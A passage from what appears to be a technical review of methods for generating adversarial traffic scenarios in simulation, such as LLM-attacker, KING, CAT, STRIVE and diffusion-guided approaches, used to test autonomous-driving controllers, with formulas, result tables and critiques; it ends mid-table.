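Here $\tau_{\max}$ is the time to collision at which the weight is one half, and $\beta$ sets how gradually the weight changes around that point. With $\tau_{\max}$ at 4 seconds and $\beta$ at 1 second, the cut-in at 2.4 seconds would get a weight of 0.83, and a pair 8 seconds from collision would get 0.02. The program drops the weak links and looks for groups in which every vehicle is linked to every other. It ranks these groups by total weight, then counts how often each vehicle appears in a top group over the whole run. The vehicles with the highest counts become candidates, and a small language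 model removes unsuitable ones, such as parked cars that block nothing.

The selected vehicles then form a chain. A distant vehicle acts on an intermediate one, which acts on one near the tested vehicle, and only this last vehicle interacts directly with the tested vehicle. The distant vehicle can't be in a lane next to the tested vehicle's. For instance, a car far ahead and two lanes over could cut into the lane between them. This could force a car in that lane to brake and the one behind it to swerve into the tested vehicle's path. A rule that selects only nearby vehicles would never select the first car.

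### A language model that writes the selection rule

In LLM-attacker, the language model writes a short program that scores vehicles and picks the adversaries in every scene, so the model does not evaluate each scene itself. Mei and colleagues used LLaMA 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, a fairly small model, in three roles.

The first prompt describes the task and the available data, which are the states of the tested vehicle and the background vehicles. It instructs the model to work out which factors matter, how they change over time and how to weight them, and then to write the scoring function. The function picks adversaries in a set of scenes, a separate program gives them dangerous paths, and the simulator records how often the tested vehicle collides. A second prompt gives the model the current and previous versions of the code with their success rates, and requests suggestions. A third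 requests new code based on those suggestions.

This cycle repeats. Because the model's answers vary, each round can produce several versions of the function, which are compared in a small simulation. Once the success rate is high, the model is at first allowed to suggest only minor changes, such as new weights, since a large rewrite can ruin a good function. Three full trials each ended with a success rate of at least 83% and took 4.4 hours on average, about half of it spent on simulation. After that, picking adversaries in a new scene requires no language model.

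Mei and colleagues compared the rules on Waymo scenes in MetaDrive, with one to five adversaries. The tested vehicle either replayed its recorded path or drove under a controller trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). The table gives the tested vehicle's collision rates.

| Selection rule | One adversary: replay | One: trained controller | Two: replay | Two: trained controller | Five: replay | Five: trained controller |
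|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 18.1% | 22.1% | 39.0% | 26.9% | 63.8% | 36.9% |
| Shortest time to collision | 54.2% | 37.9% | 76.3% | 45.4% | 87.5% | 54.0% |
| Kinetic field | 57.7% | 37.5% | 83.1% | 44.6% | 91.9% | 54.8% |
| LLM-attacker | 63.5% | 45.0% | 90.4% | 50.8% | 93.5% | 54.8% |

Selection matters most when there are few adversaries. With one adversary, LLM-attacker's success rate against the trained controller is seven points higher than that of the better of the two simple rules. With five, its lead over the kinetic field disappears, although the two cause collisions in different scenes. Some of the lead may come from tuning, because the cycle refined LLM-attacker's function to raise this same success rate, and Mei and colleagues don't mention using separate scenes for the comparison.

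The paper recommends two adversaries as the best balance between success and computing time, which rises from 0.20 seconds per scene with one adversary to 0.26 with two and 0.54 with five. But the second adversary helps mainly against the replayed vehicle, where it raises success by 27 points, compared with six against a controller that can brake and steer. The method treats the adversaries' future movements as independent, so two may converge on the tested vehicle, but they do not coordinate.

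Better selection also made the adversaries drive more naturally. The rate of abnormally abrupt changes in acceleration was 3.2% with random selection and 1.8% with LLM-attacker, probably because a badly placed vehicle has to drive more violently to reach its target. The two simple rules did almost as well, at 1.9% and 2.0%.

### One threat, strengthened by the surrounding traffic

*Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents ScenGE, which starts with a single threat and then alters nearby traffic to make that threat worse. ScenGE runs in CARLA, on fixed routes for eight basic traffic situations.

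In the first stage, a language model receives a harmless scene, such as a car driving across a corner, and proposes one adversary. To keep the proposal plausible, the program also gives the model relevant entries from a library of 27 driving regulations, 100 driving-licence questions and 14 typical pre-crash situations. The model specifies the adversary's type, position and behaviour, along with the road type and traffic lights. The program uses these details to fill in a template written in Scenic, a scene-description language that CARLA can run. The adversary can also be a pedestrian, as in one example where a person steps out from behind a parked truck.

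The second stage adds ten background vehicles, records their ordinary paths and picks the four most relevant to the tested vehicle and the adversary. It compares paths using an attention matrix, a table of relevance scores:

$$M_a = \frac{(\tau_{\text{ego}},\tau_{\text{adv}})\cdot(\tau_1,\dots,\tau_N)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}} + M_m + \log M_d$$

The fraction measures how closely each background path $\tau_i$ matches the paths of the tested vehicle and the adversary, scaled by the path dimension $d$. The mask $M_m$ excludes future frames, and $M_d$ gives recent frames more weight. The four vehicles with the highest total scores become collaborators. For each one, the program finds the moment with the highest score and alters the 60% of the path around that moment.

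The alteration uses three terms, which bring the vehicle closer to the tested vehicle, move it towards the line of sight between the tested vehicle and the adversary, and penalise abrupt motion. The printed formula maximises their sum, but the explanation requires all three to be small, so the signs appear to be wrong. In the pedestrian example, one car occupies the lane the tested vehicle might swerve into, and another hides the pedestrian. During the test, the altered vehicles follow their new scripted paths and do not react.

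Liu and colleagues changed one part of ScenGE at a time and averaged the results over three controllers trained by reinforcement learning. The overall score combines safety, route completion and smoothness, and a lower score means the controller drove worse.

| Version | Collision rate | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Full method: 4 altered vehicles, 60% of each path | 82.0% | 49.9% |
| 2 altered vehicles | 80.3% | 55.1% |
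| 6 altered vehicles | 78.1% | 56.1% |
| 50% of each path altered | 80.2% | 53.4% |
| 70% of each path altered | 81.1% | 52.1% |
| No mask on future frames | 79.3% | 55.6% |
| No extra weight for recent frames | 78.2% | 57.3% |
| No closeness term | 78.6% | 55.3% |
| No line-of-sight term | 79.4% | 56.8% |
| No smoothness term | 80.2% | 54.3% |
| No driving regulations | 79.4% | 52.3% |
| No licence questions | 77.4% | 55.2% |
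| No pre-crash situations | 80.5% | 52.1% |

Altering six vehicles worked less well than altering two. Liu and colleagues suggest that six get in each other's way and that their odd behaviour makes the controller cautious. With 800 scenarios per version, each rate has a random error of about 1.4 points, so the 3.9-point drop from four vehicles to six is probably real, but the 1.7-point gain from two to four could be chance.

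The line-of-sight result is puzzling because the standard controllers in SafeBench, the benchmark Liu and colleagues used, receive only four numbers: the distance to the next waypoint, forward speed, turning speed and whether there is a vehicle in front. If Liu and colleagues tested these versions, hiding the pedestrian could not have changed the controllers' input. The line-of-sight term may instead have put vehicles in the way.

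A test with LMDrive, a driving system that uses cameras and lidar, comes closer to measuring what the second stage adds. LMDrive's driving score was 87.7 on an empty route, 83.7 with the adversary alone and 80.4 with the altered traffic as well. The last drop, 3.3 points, is smaller than the reported spread of either score (4.7 and 5.5). The test also added the ten background vehicles and altered their paths at the same time. Running the same vehicles on their ordinary paths would separate the two effects.

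### Keeping one vehicle responsible for the crash

When several adversaries close in together, the tested vehicle may hit more than one, and the tester can't easily tell which manoeuvre the controller failed to handle. *KG-ASG* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses one primary adversary, which may collide with the tested vehicle, and up to two support vehicles, which restrict the tested vehicle's options without touching it. In the cut-in, the merging car would be the primary adversary. A support vehicle on the tested vehicle's other side could block a swerve, and another close behind could make hard braking risky.

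A risk formula first shortlists vehicles. A 7-billion-parameter language model, fine-tuned on 1,500 examples, then proposes a type of collision, a primary adversary, support vehicles and their roles, and the place and time of the conflict. The program gives a potential primary adversary points for distance-based risk, its shortlist score and its fit with the proposed collision. It gives a potential support vehicle points if it can block an escape route at the right moment, and deducts points if its path overlaps the primary adversary's.

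The program then chooses among candidate paths and rejects any scene in which a support vehicle hits the tested vehicle. The adversaries follow fixed paths during a run, but the program can revise those paths between runs, up to five times, based on how the tested vehicle escaped. Wang and colleagues used nine-second Waymo scenes in MetaDrive.

When the tested vehicle replayed its recorded path, KG-ASG caused a collision in 92.6% of scenes. A version without the language model and with the same limit of three adversaries reached 93.0%, but 43.6% of its scenes contained multiple collisions. KG-ASG had none because it bans second collisions. The ban lowered the collision rate by only 0.4 points, so a scene with one clear collision was nearly always available.

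The ban and the other hard rules also seem to matter more than the language model. An intermediate version used the model and role-specific paths but lacked those rules. It caused collisions in 92.8% of scenes, but the primary adversary alone hit the tested vehicle without any traffic violation in only 68.8% of scenes, compared with 92.2% for the full method.

KG-ASG identifies the vehicle responsible for the collision, but it does not measure how much the support vehicles contributed. Wang and colleagues report no results for a version with only the primary adversary. A tester could check whether the support vehicles were needed by returning them to their recorded paths and rerunning each successful scene to see if the crash still happens.

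### Adding traffic without adding adversaries

In *ScenePilot*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train one adversary to cause physically avoidable crashes on SafeBench's fixed routes in CARLA. To test the effect of harmless extra traffic, they kept the adversary unchanged and added 30 or 50 vehicles run by CARLA's ordinary traffic program to an unprotected left turn, where the tested vehicle must cross oncoming traffic.

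| Added vehicles | SAC | PPO | TD3 | Average collision rate | Average overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.507 |
| 30 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.494 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.492 |

SAC, PPO and TD3 are controllers named after the learning algorithms that trained them. Ruan and colleagues conclude that most of the difficulty still comes from the adversary, and that the extra traffic makes the test slightly harder by occupying space and changing the available gaps. The results show that extra traffic need not hinder the adversary, and that vehicle count is a poor measure of a test's difficulty, since adding 50 vehicles hardly changed the outcome.

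But this test could not have shown a large effect. Ruan and colleagues kept the 100 most dangerous runs for each traffic situation, so the controllers were already failing nearly every time. At 100 runs per controller, the rise is five more collisions in 300 runs, from 267 to 272. That increase could be due to chance, but it is also 15% of the 33 runs that had previously ended safely. In Mei and colleagues' experiment, adding a second adversary turned only about 11% of the trained controller's safe runs into collisions.

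The controllers were also poorly suited to the question. They receive only the four numbers described above, so 50 extra vehicles can change only one input, the signal for a vehicle in front. A planner that tracks every nearby vehicle might respond differently to many vehicles. Ruan and colleagues don't report how many of the added vehicles came near the junction.

The left-turn scenes that ScenePilot generated against CARLA's autopilot would be better for testing the effect of adding ordinary traffic, particularly in the lanes that the tested vehicle needs for its escape. In these scenes, the autopilot collided in 11% of runs, AIM-BEV (a planner that receives exact scene data) in 15% and TransFuser (which works from raw sensor data) in 16%, so collision rates have far more room to rise.

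## Rewriting the paths of recorded vehicles

Some methods start from a scene where nothing goes wrong, usually a recording, and change the paths of one or more vehicles until the controller fails. The road and most of the traffic stay the same, so only the altered paths need checking for realism.

A vehicle that can move in any way at all can always hit the tested vehicle, so the search has to weigh danger against plausibility. Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues (2022), in *KING*, do this by minimising a sum of three costs:

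$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \phi_{\text{hit}} + \lambda\,\phi_{\text{contact}} + \gamma\,\phi_{\text{off-road}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the list of acceleration and steering values that produce the adversaries' paths. The first cost is the average distance between the tested vehicle and its closest adversary. The second rises when two adversaries come within a safety margin of each other, and the third rises when an adversary nears the edge of the road. $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ weight these two penalties. Other methods reject implausible paths outright, or multiply danger by plausibility. To find a good path, they use trial and error, follow the slope of the cost, or choose from a ready-made list.

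### Trial and error

*AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021) treats the driving system as a black box. It searches by proposing a path, scoring how badly the system performs, and using that score to propose another path.

AdvSim describes each path with a bicycle model, which simplifies a car to one steering front wheel and one rear wheel. The model calculates where the car goes from a starting state and a series of accelerations and changes in curvature, so the car can't slide sideways or turn on the spot. The search varies the accelerations and changes in curvature within limits and can also shift the starting position, heading and speed.

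The program also samples a set of acceptable paths, which collide with neither other road users nor the human driver's recorded path. It replaces each proposal with the nearest path in this set. The tested controller can therefore always avoid the adversary by driving as the human did.

AdvSim tests full driving systems, so moving a car also requires editing the laser data. The program erases the car from the recorded scan, fills in the background, and draws the car in its new position, where it hides whatever is behind it.

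Wang, Pun and colleagues used six-second scenes recorded in several North American cities. With one adversary, the collision rate of P3, one of the tested systems, rose from 8.5% to 32.0%. The rates of three other systems rose by 5 to 28 percentage points. P3's collision rate depended heavily on the score used in the search. It was 32.0% when the score rewarded both collisions and departures from the human's path, but 13.5% when the search only minimised the closest distance to the tested vehicle.

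Each trial took about three seconds of GPU time. Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of which paths look promising, used 75 trials, or just under four minutes. A genetic algorithm, which recombines the best paths found so far, used 1,600 trials and took 80 minutes but caused fewer collisions (23.3% against 28.5%). The 28.5% is odd because every other measurement matches the run that gave 32.0%, but Bayesian optimisation caused more collisions with either figure.

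The main weakness is that the program lets the tested system plan only once, using one second of laser data to plan the next five seconds. A controller that replanned as it drove might avoid some of these collisions.

### Following the slope of the cost

A black-box trial returns only a score, but KING also calculates how to change each control to improve that score. For example, if the adversary brakes 1 m/s² harder for one quarter-second step, its speed is 0.25 m/s lower for the rest of the run, and four seconds later it is about 1 m further back. Because the bicycle model is a chain of simple formulas, KING can calculate such effects for every control at once. It then adjusts all the controls slightly, reruns the simulation with the controller driving the tested vehicle, and repeats until that vehicle collides or time runs out.

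An adversary's movement affects the distance directly, by changing the adversary's position, and indirectly, by changing what the controller observes and therefore where the tested vehicle goes. KING leaves out the indirect effect when it calculates the slope, although the controller still reacts in each new simulation. This makes the slope less accurate, but the program needs no access to the controller's inner workings, and each round takes 1.9 seconds instead of 3.3. With 180 seconds of GPU time per route, the simplified version found collisions in 82.5% of searches, compared with 75.8% for the full calculation and 68.3% for the best black-box search that Hanselmann and colleagues tried.

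KING's original experiments used simulated traffic rather than recorded traffic. They ran on 80 routes in four of CARLA's built-in towns, where a rule-based driver first steered the background vehicles to create an ordinary scene. Each run lasted 20 seconds at four steps per second, which gave 160 control values per adversary.

Both AdvSim and KING become less successful at causing collisions when they control many vehicles:

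| Adversaries | AdvSim: collision rate of P3 | KING: successful searches against AIM-BEV |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.0% | 86.3% |
| 2 | 33.5% | 82.5% |
| 3 | 30.6% | not tested |
| 4 | 28.4% | 78.8% |
| 5 | 26.9% | not tested |

KING's drop from one adversary to four is only six routes, so it could be chance. Still, Mei and colleagues found the opposite, with each added adversary causing more collisions. The difference is probably because KING counts a search as failed if any adversary leaves the road or hits another one, so each extra vehicle adds a way to fail. AdvSim also samples only a limited number of acceptable paths per vehicle. Its extra adversaries did make driving harder in other ways, since P3's predictions of other vehicles' positions grew steadily worse.

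*ReGentS* (Yin, Khayatan and colleagues, 2024) applied KING's method to recorded Waymo scenes with up to 32 road users, using Waymax, which can calculate the gradients itself. The success rate fell from about 80% in CARLA to 49%, and the failures revealed several problems with using distance as the objective.

The optimiser tends to keep using whichever vehicle is closest at the start as the adversary, even if that vehicle is parked and a turning car would be a better choice. Averaging the distance over the whole run can also pull a car back towards the tested vehicle after the car has begun to turn off.

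The steering slope causes a subtler problem. If a car ahead of the tested vehicle already points slightly left, turning it further left reduces its forward motion, which at first shortens the distance between the two. The optimiser therefore steers the car away from the tested vehicle, more sharply each round. The car may end up swinging left and then right, when braking alone would have caused the collision. A car behind the tested vehicle lines up with it and runs into its rear, which the controller can seldom prevent.

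ReGentS blocks steering changes for cars that stay ahead of the tested car and angled away from it. It also excludes stationary vehicles and those that spend most of the scene directly behind the tested car. Yin and colleagues used 200 scenes, but their controller already collided in 51 of them without an adversary. In the remaining 149, the number of successes rose from 73 to 90, a rate of 60%. The team allowed up to 500 rounds per scene but does not report computing time. Excluding stationary vehicles rules out the parked car that suddenly pulls out, a hazard that *Challenger* generates.

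Although ReGentS handles 32 road users, the collision cost acts on only one of them at a time.

### Choosing among predicted paths

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, don't construct a path at all. They use DenseTNT, a neural network trained to predict where vehicles will go, which proposes 32 paths for the adversary and gives each a probability. The program then scores path $i$ as

$$\text{score}(i) = P_i \sum_j Q_j\,C_{ij}$$

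where $P_i$ is the predictor's probability for the path and $Q_j$ is the probability that the tested vehicle takes path $j$. If the two paths never collide, $C_{ij}$ is zero. If they first collide at step $k$, it is $0.99^k$, which favours early collisions because predictions become less certain with time. At ten steps per second, a collision after 2.4 seconds counts for 0.79 and one after eight seconds for 0.45.

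Here is a simplified example with three candidates, in which the sum has already been reduced to one collision probability per path:

| Candidate path | Predictor's probability | Collision probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in its lane | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Merges with a short gap | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| Cuts in abruptly | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

The program selects the short merge. The abrupt cut-in is more than twice as likely to cause a collision, but the predictor assigns it only a third of the short merge's probability. With the other scores unchanged, the program would select the cut-in if its predicted probability were above 0.12/0.9, or about 0.133. A small error in the predictor can therefore change which attack the program selects, and errors are most likely for rare manoeuvres, which seldom appear in the training data.

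Multiplication also gives a score of zero to any path with no chance of a collision, however natural the path is. If none of the 32 paths crosses the tested vehicle's path, CAT cannot produce an attack, whereas KING could keep adjusting a path until the two crossed.

CAT estimates the tested vehicle's likely paths from its most recent runs in the same scene. Zhang and colleagues compared estimates based on one run with estimates based on five, using 100 Waymo scenes in MetaDrive. Each scene had one adversary, a vehicle that the dataset marks as interacting with the recording car. The other vehicles moved only to avoid hitting each other. The table shows how often the tested vehicle collided.

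| What drives the tested vehicle | No attack | Attack based on one run | Attack based on five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of its recorded path | 0% | 91% | 91% |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 34% | 71% | 86% |
| Controller trained by reinforcement learning | 14% | 62% | 69% |

Generating an attack took 0.66 seconds per scene with one run and 3.34 seconds with five. The extra runs made no difference against replay, which always follows the same path, but they helped against the two drivers that respond to traffic. Those drivers also collided fairly often without an attack, so the adversary accounts for only part of their collision rates.

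CAT's speed matters because Zhang and colleagues designed it for training, which requires a new attack for each training run. For a one-off test, a few minutes per scene may be acceptable.

### Attacking a recording of the controller

CAT bases all its attacks on the assumption that the controller will drive much as it did before. *Driving in Corner Case* (Geng, Du and colleagues, 2025) makes this assumption easy to see by dividing the test into two runs. Its platform tests driving systems that work from camera images. It takes recorded Waymo scenes, simulates the traffic in MetaDrive, and uses an image generator to produce what the cameras would show.

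In the first run, all background vehicles replay the recording while the tested system drives, and the platform records the path it takes. DenseTNT then proposes 32 paths for one adversary. The platform scores each one against the recorded path:

$$\text{score}(i) = p_i \cdot c_i^{\,w_c} \cdot e^{-w_j J_i}$$

As in CAT, $p_i$ is the predictor's probability and $c_i$ is higher for earlier collisions. The last factor is new and lowers the score of jerky paths; $J_i$ measures how abruptly the acceleration changes. The weights $w_c$ and $w_j$ set how much collision and smoothness count. In the second run, the adversary follows the highest-scoring path while the tested system drives the scene again.

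Geng and colleagues tested two systems, UniAD and VAD, on more than 500 scenes. The share of scenes completed fell from 86.7% to 39.8% for UniAD and from 80.6% to 40.8% for VAD. Generating images probably takes most of the computing time. The generator takes about 1.5 seconds per item, and the system needs new images twice per simulated second, so each simulated second takes at least three seconds to compute in both runs.

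The tested system can react during the second run, but the adversary can't. Suppose the tested vehicle held 15 m/s in the first run. The platform chooses to have a car cut in 12 m ahead at 10 m/s, which would cause a collision after 2.4 seconds if the tested vehicle repeated its recorded motion. In the second run, the controller brakes at 2 m/s² as soon as the car cuts in. After 2.5 seconds it has matched the other car's speed, the gap has shrunk by 6.25 m, and the danger is over. A reactive adversary could also brake and create the danger again, but this one follows its chosen path.

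If the other vehicles also replay the recording in the second run, braking for the adversary can cause the false collisions typical of log replay, such as being hit from behind. The platform's published scores don't separate these from collisions with the adversary.

Comparing the tested vehicle's paths in the two runs would help to explain a failure. The controller never reacted if the paths are the same until the impact, and it reacted too late or in the wrong way if they separate earlier. Geng and colleagues show both outcomes in one scene, where UniAD's plan began to swerve but the vehicle still collided, while VAD made no attempt to avoid the adversary.

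*Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) follows the same procedure as *Driving in Corner Case*. It records the controller, attacks the recording and simulates the scene again, which it calls open-loop evaluation even though the controller can react in the final simulation. Wang and colleagues report in the KG-ASG paper that, under a similar protocol, CAT caused collisions in 91% of scenes when the tested vehicle replayed its path and in 30% when a trained controller drove. The 30% is far below the 69% in CAT's own experiment, so the result depends heavily on which trained controller is driving.

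KING's results show that a fixed attack can easily fail after the controller gets more training. Hanselmann and colleagues collected scenes in which the AIM-BEV controller always collided, then trained it further on ordinary traffic alone. Its collision rate in the held-out test scenes fell from 100% to 57%. They suggest that a different driving style may be enough to avoid some attacks. Adding dangerous scenes to the training lowered the rate to 29%, so ordinary training accounted for about 60% of the total improvement.

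AdvSim's attacks were also much less effective when Wang, Pun and colleagues tested them on a system other than the one they were designed for. P3 collided in 32.0% of the scenes designed for it, but in only 14.0% of those designed for another system, NMP. In scenes designed for a simple imitation-learning system, P3 collided 6.8% of the time, slightly less than the 8.5% in the unaltered recordings. Comparing controllers on a saved set of attacks is therefore biased against the controller the attacks were designed for. Running a new search for each controller avoids this bias, but then the controllers face different tests.

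### What later methods changed

The most direct remedy for a missed attack is to try again, as KG-ASG does when it revises its paths between runs. It aims at the path the controller has just driven and adjusts for how the controller escaped. If the controller braked early, the next attack reveals the danger later, and if it steered away, the next attack blocks that side. If the vehicles reached the conflict point at different times, KG-ASG adjusts the timing. In the last round, it can also make small changes to the end of the primary adversary's path.

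Retrying raised the average time per scene from 5.5 to 10.9 seconds. The collision rate rose by 8.0 percentage points against the Intelligent Driver Model and by 7.2 and 14.0 points against two other controllers. Some of this increase may come from more attempts rather than better targeting.

KG-ASG's results also suggest that a predictor's paths can't be assumed to be realistic. When the program checked only traffic rules, 89.8% of cases broke its acceleration limits. Adding a physical check reduced this to 13.0%, and the attack success rate barely changed (92.4% against 92.6%). Plausible alternatives were evidently available, but they had not scored higher.

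Other work has changed the score. *RCG* (2025) replaces CAT's hand-made score with one learned from real crashes. Controllers trained on the resulting scenes had success rates 9.2% higher on average across seven tests. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) uses the controller's recent runs to estimate the reward it would earn against each candidate path. The controller loses reward for leaving the road as well as for colliding, so the attack can target both kinds of failure. The program picks a path at random, favoring those with lower estimated reward, which makes the attacks more varied. It then retrains the predictor to propose more paths that lower the current controller's reward.

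The gradient-based approach has changed less. *SAGA* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) still passes gradients through a bicycle model and reports a success rate only 2% better than KING's.

*Challenger* picks a background vehicle at random from a recorded nuScenes scene and looks for a path that comes close to the tested vehicle without hitting it. Like AdvSim, it requires the recording car's original path to remain safe, and it discards the scene otherwise. CAT and the two-run platform have no such check, because they choose the adversary's path to collide with one the tested vehicle has already driven.

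## Steering learned traffic models towards danger

CAT can only choose among the 32 paths that its predictor proposes for one adversary. A model that generates the motion of every vehicle in a scene gives the search more options, and it also serves as a traffic prior, a measure of how likely a given motion is. But recorded driving contains almost no collisions, so a model trained on it seldom generates dangerous scenes on its own. A tester has to steer it towards them while preserving the other driving behaviour it learned.

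### Searching in a compressed code

*Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) presents STRIVE, which compresses each vehicle's future motion into a short list of numbers, its code. During training, one network takes a vehicle's recorded past and future and produces the code. A second network, the decoder, turns the codes of all vehicles back into paths. A third takes only the past and the map and predicts which codes are likely. The training penalises decoded paths that differ from the recorded ones, codes to which the third network assigns low probability, and collisions.

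The decoder advances all vehicles together, one step at a time, so changing one vehicle's code can also change how its neighbours drive. It outputs accelerations, which a bicycle model converts into positions.

STRIVE creates an attack by starting from a recorded scene and adjusting the codes of all background vehicles at once. It treats the tested controller as a black box, so it can't compute gradients through the controller. Instead, it gives the tested vehicle a code too, keeps adjusting that code so that the decoded path matches what the controller actually did, and computes gradients through the decoded path. With a rule-based planner, the decoded path still differed from the controller's actual path by about 1.2 m at the end of the search.

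Nobody picks the adversary in advance. The search minimises

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\delta_t^i\,(d_t^i)^2,\qquad \delta_t^i=\frac{e^{-d_t^i}}{\sum_{j}\sum_{u}e^{-d_u^j}}$$

where $d_t^i$ is the distance in metres between background vehicle $i$ and the tested vehicle's stand-in at step $t$. The weights $\delta_t^i$ add up to one and favour the closest approach. If one car is 3 m away and another 6 m away at a single step, the first gets 95% of the weight and the second 5%.

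Another term penalises unlikely codes, but STRIVE uses the same per-vehicle weights to reduce this penalty. It would therefore be 5% of its normal size for the first car and 95% for the second. Rempe and colleagues found this necessary because a strong penalty on every vehicle made collisions hard to produce. The bicycle model still limits how the adversary can move, but the learned model constrains the bystanders much more than it constrains the adversary.

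The rule-based planner collided in 27.4% of the altered scenes, compared with 1.2% of the originals. In 87% of cases, a second search found a path that would have avoided the collision. Head-on collisions were the most common, probably because this planner cannot change lanes.

Rempe and colleagues also compared STRIVE with a search that directly changed the accelerations of one pre-chosen adversary, much as AdvSim does. In scenes where both methods caused a collision, STRIVE's adversaries accelerated about half as hard (0.98 against 2.00 m/s²) and left the drivable area less often (10.8% against 16.5%). This supports using a learned model, but STRIVE's adversary was also not fixed in advance, which may account for some of the difference.

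### Steering the removal of noise

A diffusion model is a network trained to recover a recorded path after noise has been added to it in many small steps. It generates a new path by starting with pure noise and removing the noise step by step.

Zhong, Rempe and colleagues (2022), in *Guided Conditional Diffusion for Controllable Traffic Simulation*, introduced CTG, which steers this process. Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end Conditional Diffusion for Realistic and Controllable Visual Traffic Scenario Generation*, write one steered step as

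$$\tau^{k-1}\sim\mathcal{N}\!\left(\mu_\theta(\tau^k,k,c)-\Sigma^k g^k,\ \Sigma^k\right),\qquad g^k=\nabla_{\tau^k}\,J\!\left(\hat{\tau}^0_\theta(\tau^k,k,c)\right)$$

Here $\tau^k$ is the path at noise level $k$, which counts down to zero, and $c$ is the scene around the vehicle. The network, with trained parameters $\theta$, outputs $\mu_\theta$, a proposed mean for the slightly cleaner path $\tau^{k-1}$. The program draws that path from $\mathcal{N}$, a normal distribution with preset variance $\Sigma^k$. $\hat{\tau}^0_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the fully clean path. $J$ is a function that decreases as this estimate gets closer to what the tester wants, and $g^k$ is its gradient, the direction in which $J$ increases fastest. Setting $g^k$ to zero gives ordinary, unsteered traffic.

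Suppose the path is just one number, the adversary's sideways distance from the centre of the tested vehicle's lane. The estimate is 3.5 m, $J$ is the square of that distance, and the variance is 0.1. The gradient is 7, so the guidance moves the average 0.1 × 7 = 0.7 m closer to the lane centre. At the next step, the network cleans the path again and may move it part of the way back, because cars in its training data rarely merge there.

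CTG applies the noise to accelerations and turning rates, then calculates positions from them with a simple vehicle model. Without the vehicle model, the share of vehicles that crashed or left the road rose from 16% to 61%.

Zhong, Rempe and colleagues designed CTG for general control and did not test it with attacks. It steers traffic using formal rules, such as staying below a speed limit, and measures how far a path is from breaking them. In the speed-limit test, unguided traffic had a violation score of 1.38. Choosing the best of several unguided samples lowered it only to 1.33, while guidance alone lowered it to 0.04. Sampling more ordinary traffic is therefore a poor way to get unusual behaviour, especially attacks, which are more unusual than obeying a speed limit.

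CTG runs its model separately for each vehicle, although guidance can link the vehicles' behaviour. Its successor CTG++, from *Language-Guided Traffic Simulation via Scene-Level Diffusion* (2023), generates behaviour for all vehicles in the scene together and derives the guidance objective from a user's request.

Safe-Sim applied guided diffusion to attacks in closed loop. Pal and colleagues describe it as focused on intersections and reliant on proposed paths to guide the adversary. Their own system, for nuPlan, works mainly on fast roads and has no proposed paths. Instead, it combines several costs:

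- The cut-in cost is the average squared sideways distance from the centre of the tested vehicle's lane.
- The braking cost penalises the adversary for travelling further than a gradually slowing car would.
- The time-to-collision cost rewards a close approach, and another cost keeps the adversary on the road.

If the time-to-collision cost aims the adversary at the tested vehicle's current position, it tends to produce abrupt crashes that leave no time to react. Pal and colleagues therefore compare the adversary's position at one moment with the tested vehicle's position slightly later. At 15 m/s, a lead of one second moves the target 15 m ahead, so the adversary arrives in front of the tested vehicle instead of hitting its side.

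The costs can also take effect in sequence. If the adversary is too far ahead for a dangerous cut-in, the system first makes it brake and then makes it merge. In the cut-in and braking tests, both planners only braked and never tried to steer around the adversary.

### Vehicles generated and vehicles steered

In Pal and colleagues' system, the model predicts the motion of several vehicles jointly, but it drives only the adversary, and the costs guide only that vehicle. The other vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model, and everything else replays its logged motion. The adversary can adapt to the tested vehicle at every simulation step.

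Li, Ge and colleagues similarly divide the traffic in CARLA, using a diffusion model to drive only the vehicles most likely to meet the tested one and rules to drive the rest. Guidance towards a collision starts only once one of the model-driven vehicles is close to the tested one. Against one rule-based controller, it raised collisions from 5.7 to 20.8 per kilometre.

Guo and colleagues generate all the background traffic with a diffusion model, which they steer with two guidance terms. An adversarial term rewards failure and applies only to the selected adversaries, while a realism term keeps all the background vehicles physically plausible and obeying traffic rules. With only the realism term, the tested vehicle collided in 3.6% of runs. With only the adversarial term, it collided in 87.9% of runs, but vehicles left the road in 1.44%. With both terms, it collided in 51.4% of runs and vehicles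 left the road in 0.10%.

Denoising tends to undo an attack, so the program blends in a rough plan of the intended interaction partway through. That way, the early steps don't have to find a rare manoeuvre by chance. This raised the collision rate from 51.4% to 57.1%, a small gain compared with the effect of the two cost functions.

### Choosing among likely next moves

*SaFeR* generates traffic one move at a time, much as a language model generates text. Each move, or motion token, combines one of 63 accelerations with one of 63 turning rates, giving 3,969 possible tokens. A network trained on Waymo recordings assigns each token a probability based on the map and the vehicles' movements so far.

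The program would sample from these probabilities to simulate ordinary traffic. For the adversary, it considers only the 20 most likely tokens. A second network estimates whether the tested vehicle could still avoid a collision after each one, and the program rejects those that would make a crash unavoidable. From the rest, it picks the token that brings the adversary closest to the tested vehicle. If all 20 would make a crash unavoidable, it picks the least bad one. The program repeats this selection twice per simulated second.

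Twenty tokens allow little freedom at any one moment. If they formed a block of four accelerations by five turning rates, they would span only about 0.5 m/s² and 0.2 radians per second. But the choices accumulate, because once the adversary has begun to drift towards the next lane, continuing becomes likely, and the next set of 20 tokens can take it further.

The table shows how the results change when the number of tokens changes or a component is missing. The collision rate is for a tested vehicle that replays its recorded path, and the solution rate is for one driven by a reactive planner. A high solution rate means the scenes remained solvable. The last two columns show how far the adversary's speeds and accelerations differ from recorded driving.

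| Version | Collision rate | Solution rate | Speed mismatch | Acceleration mismatch |
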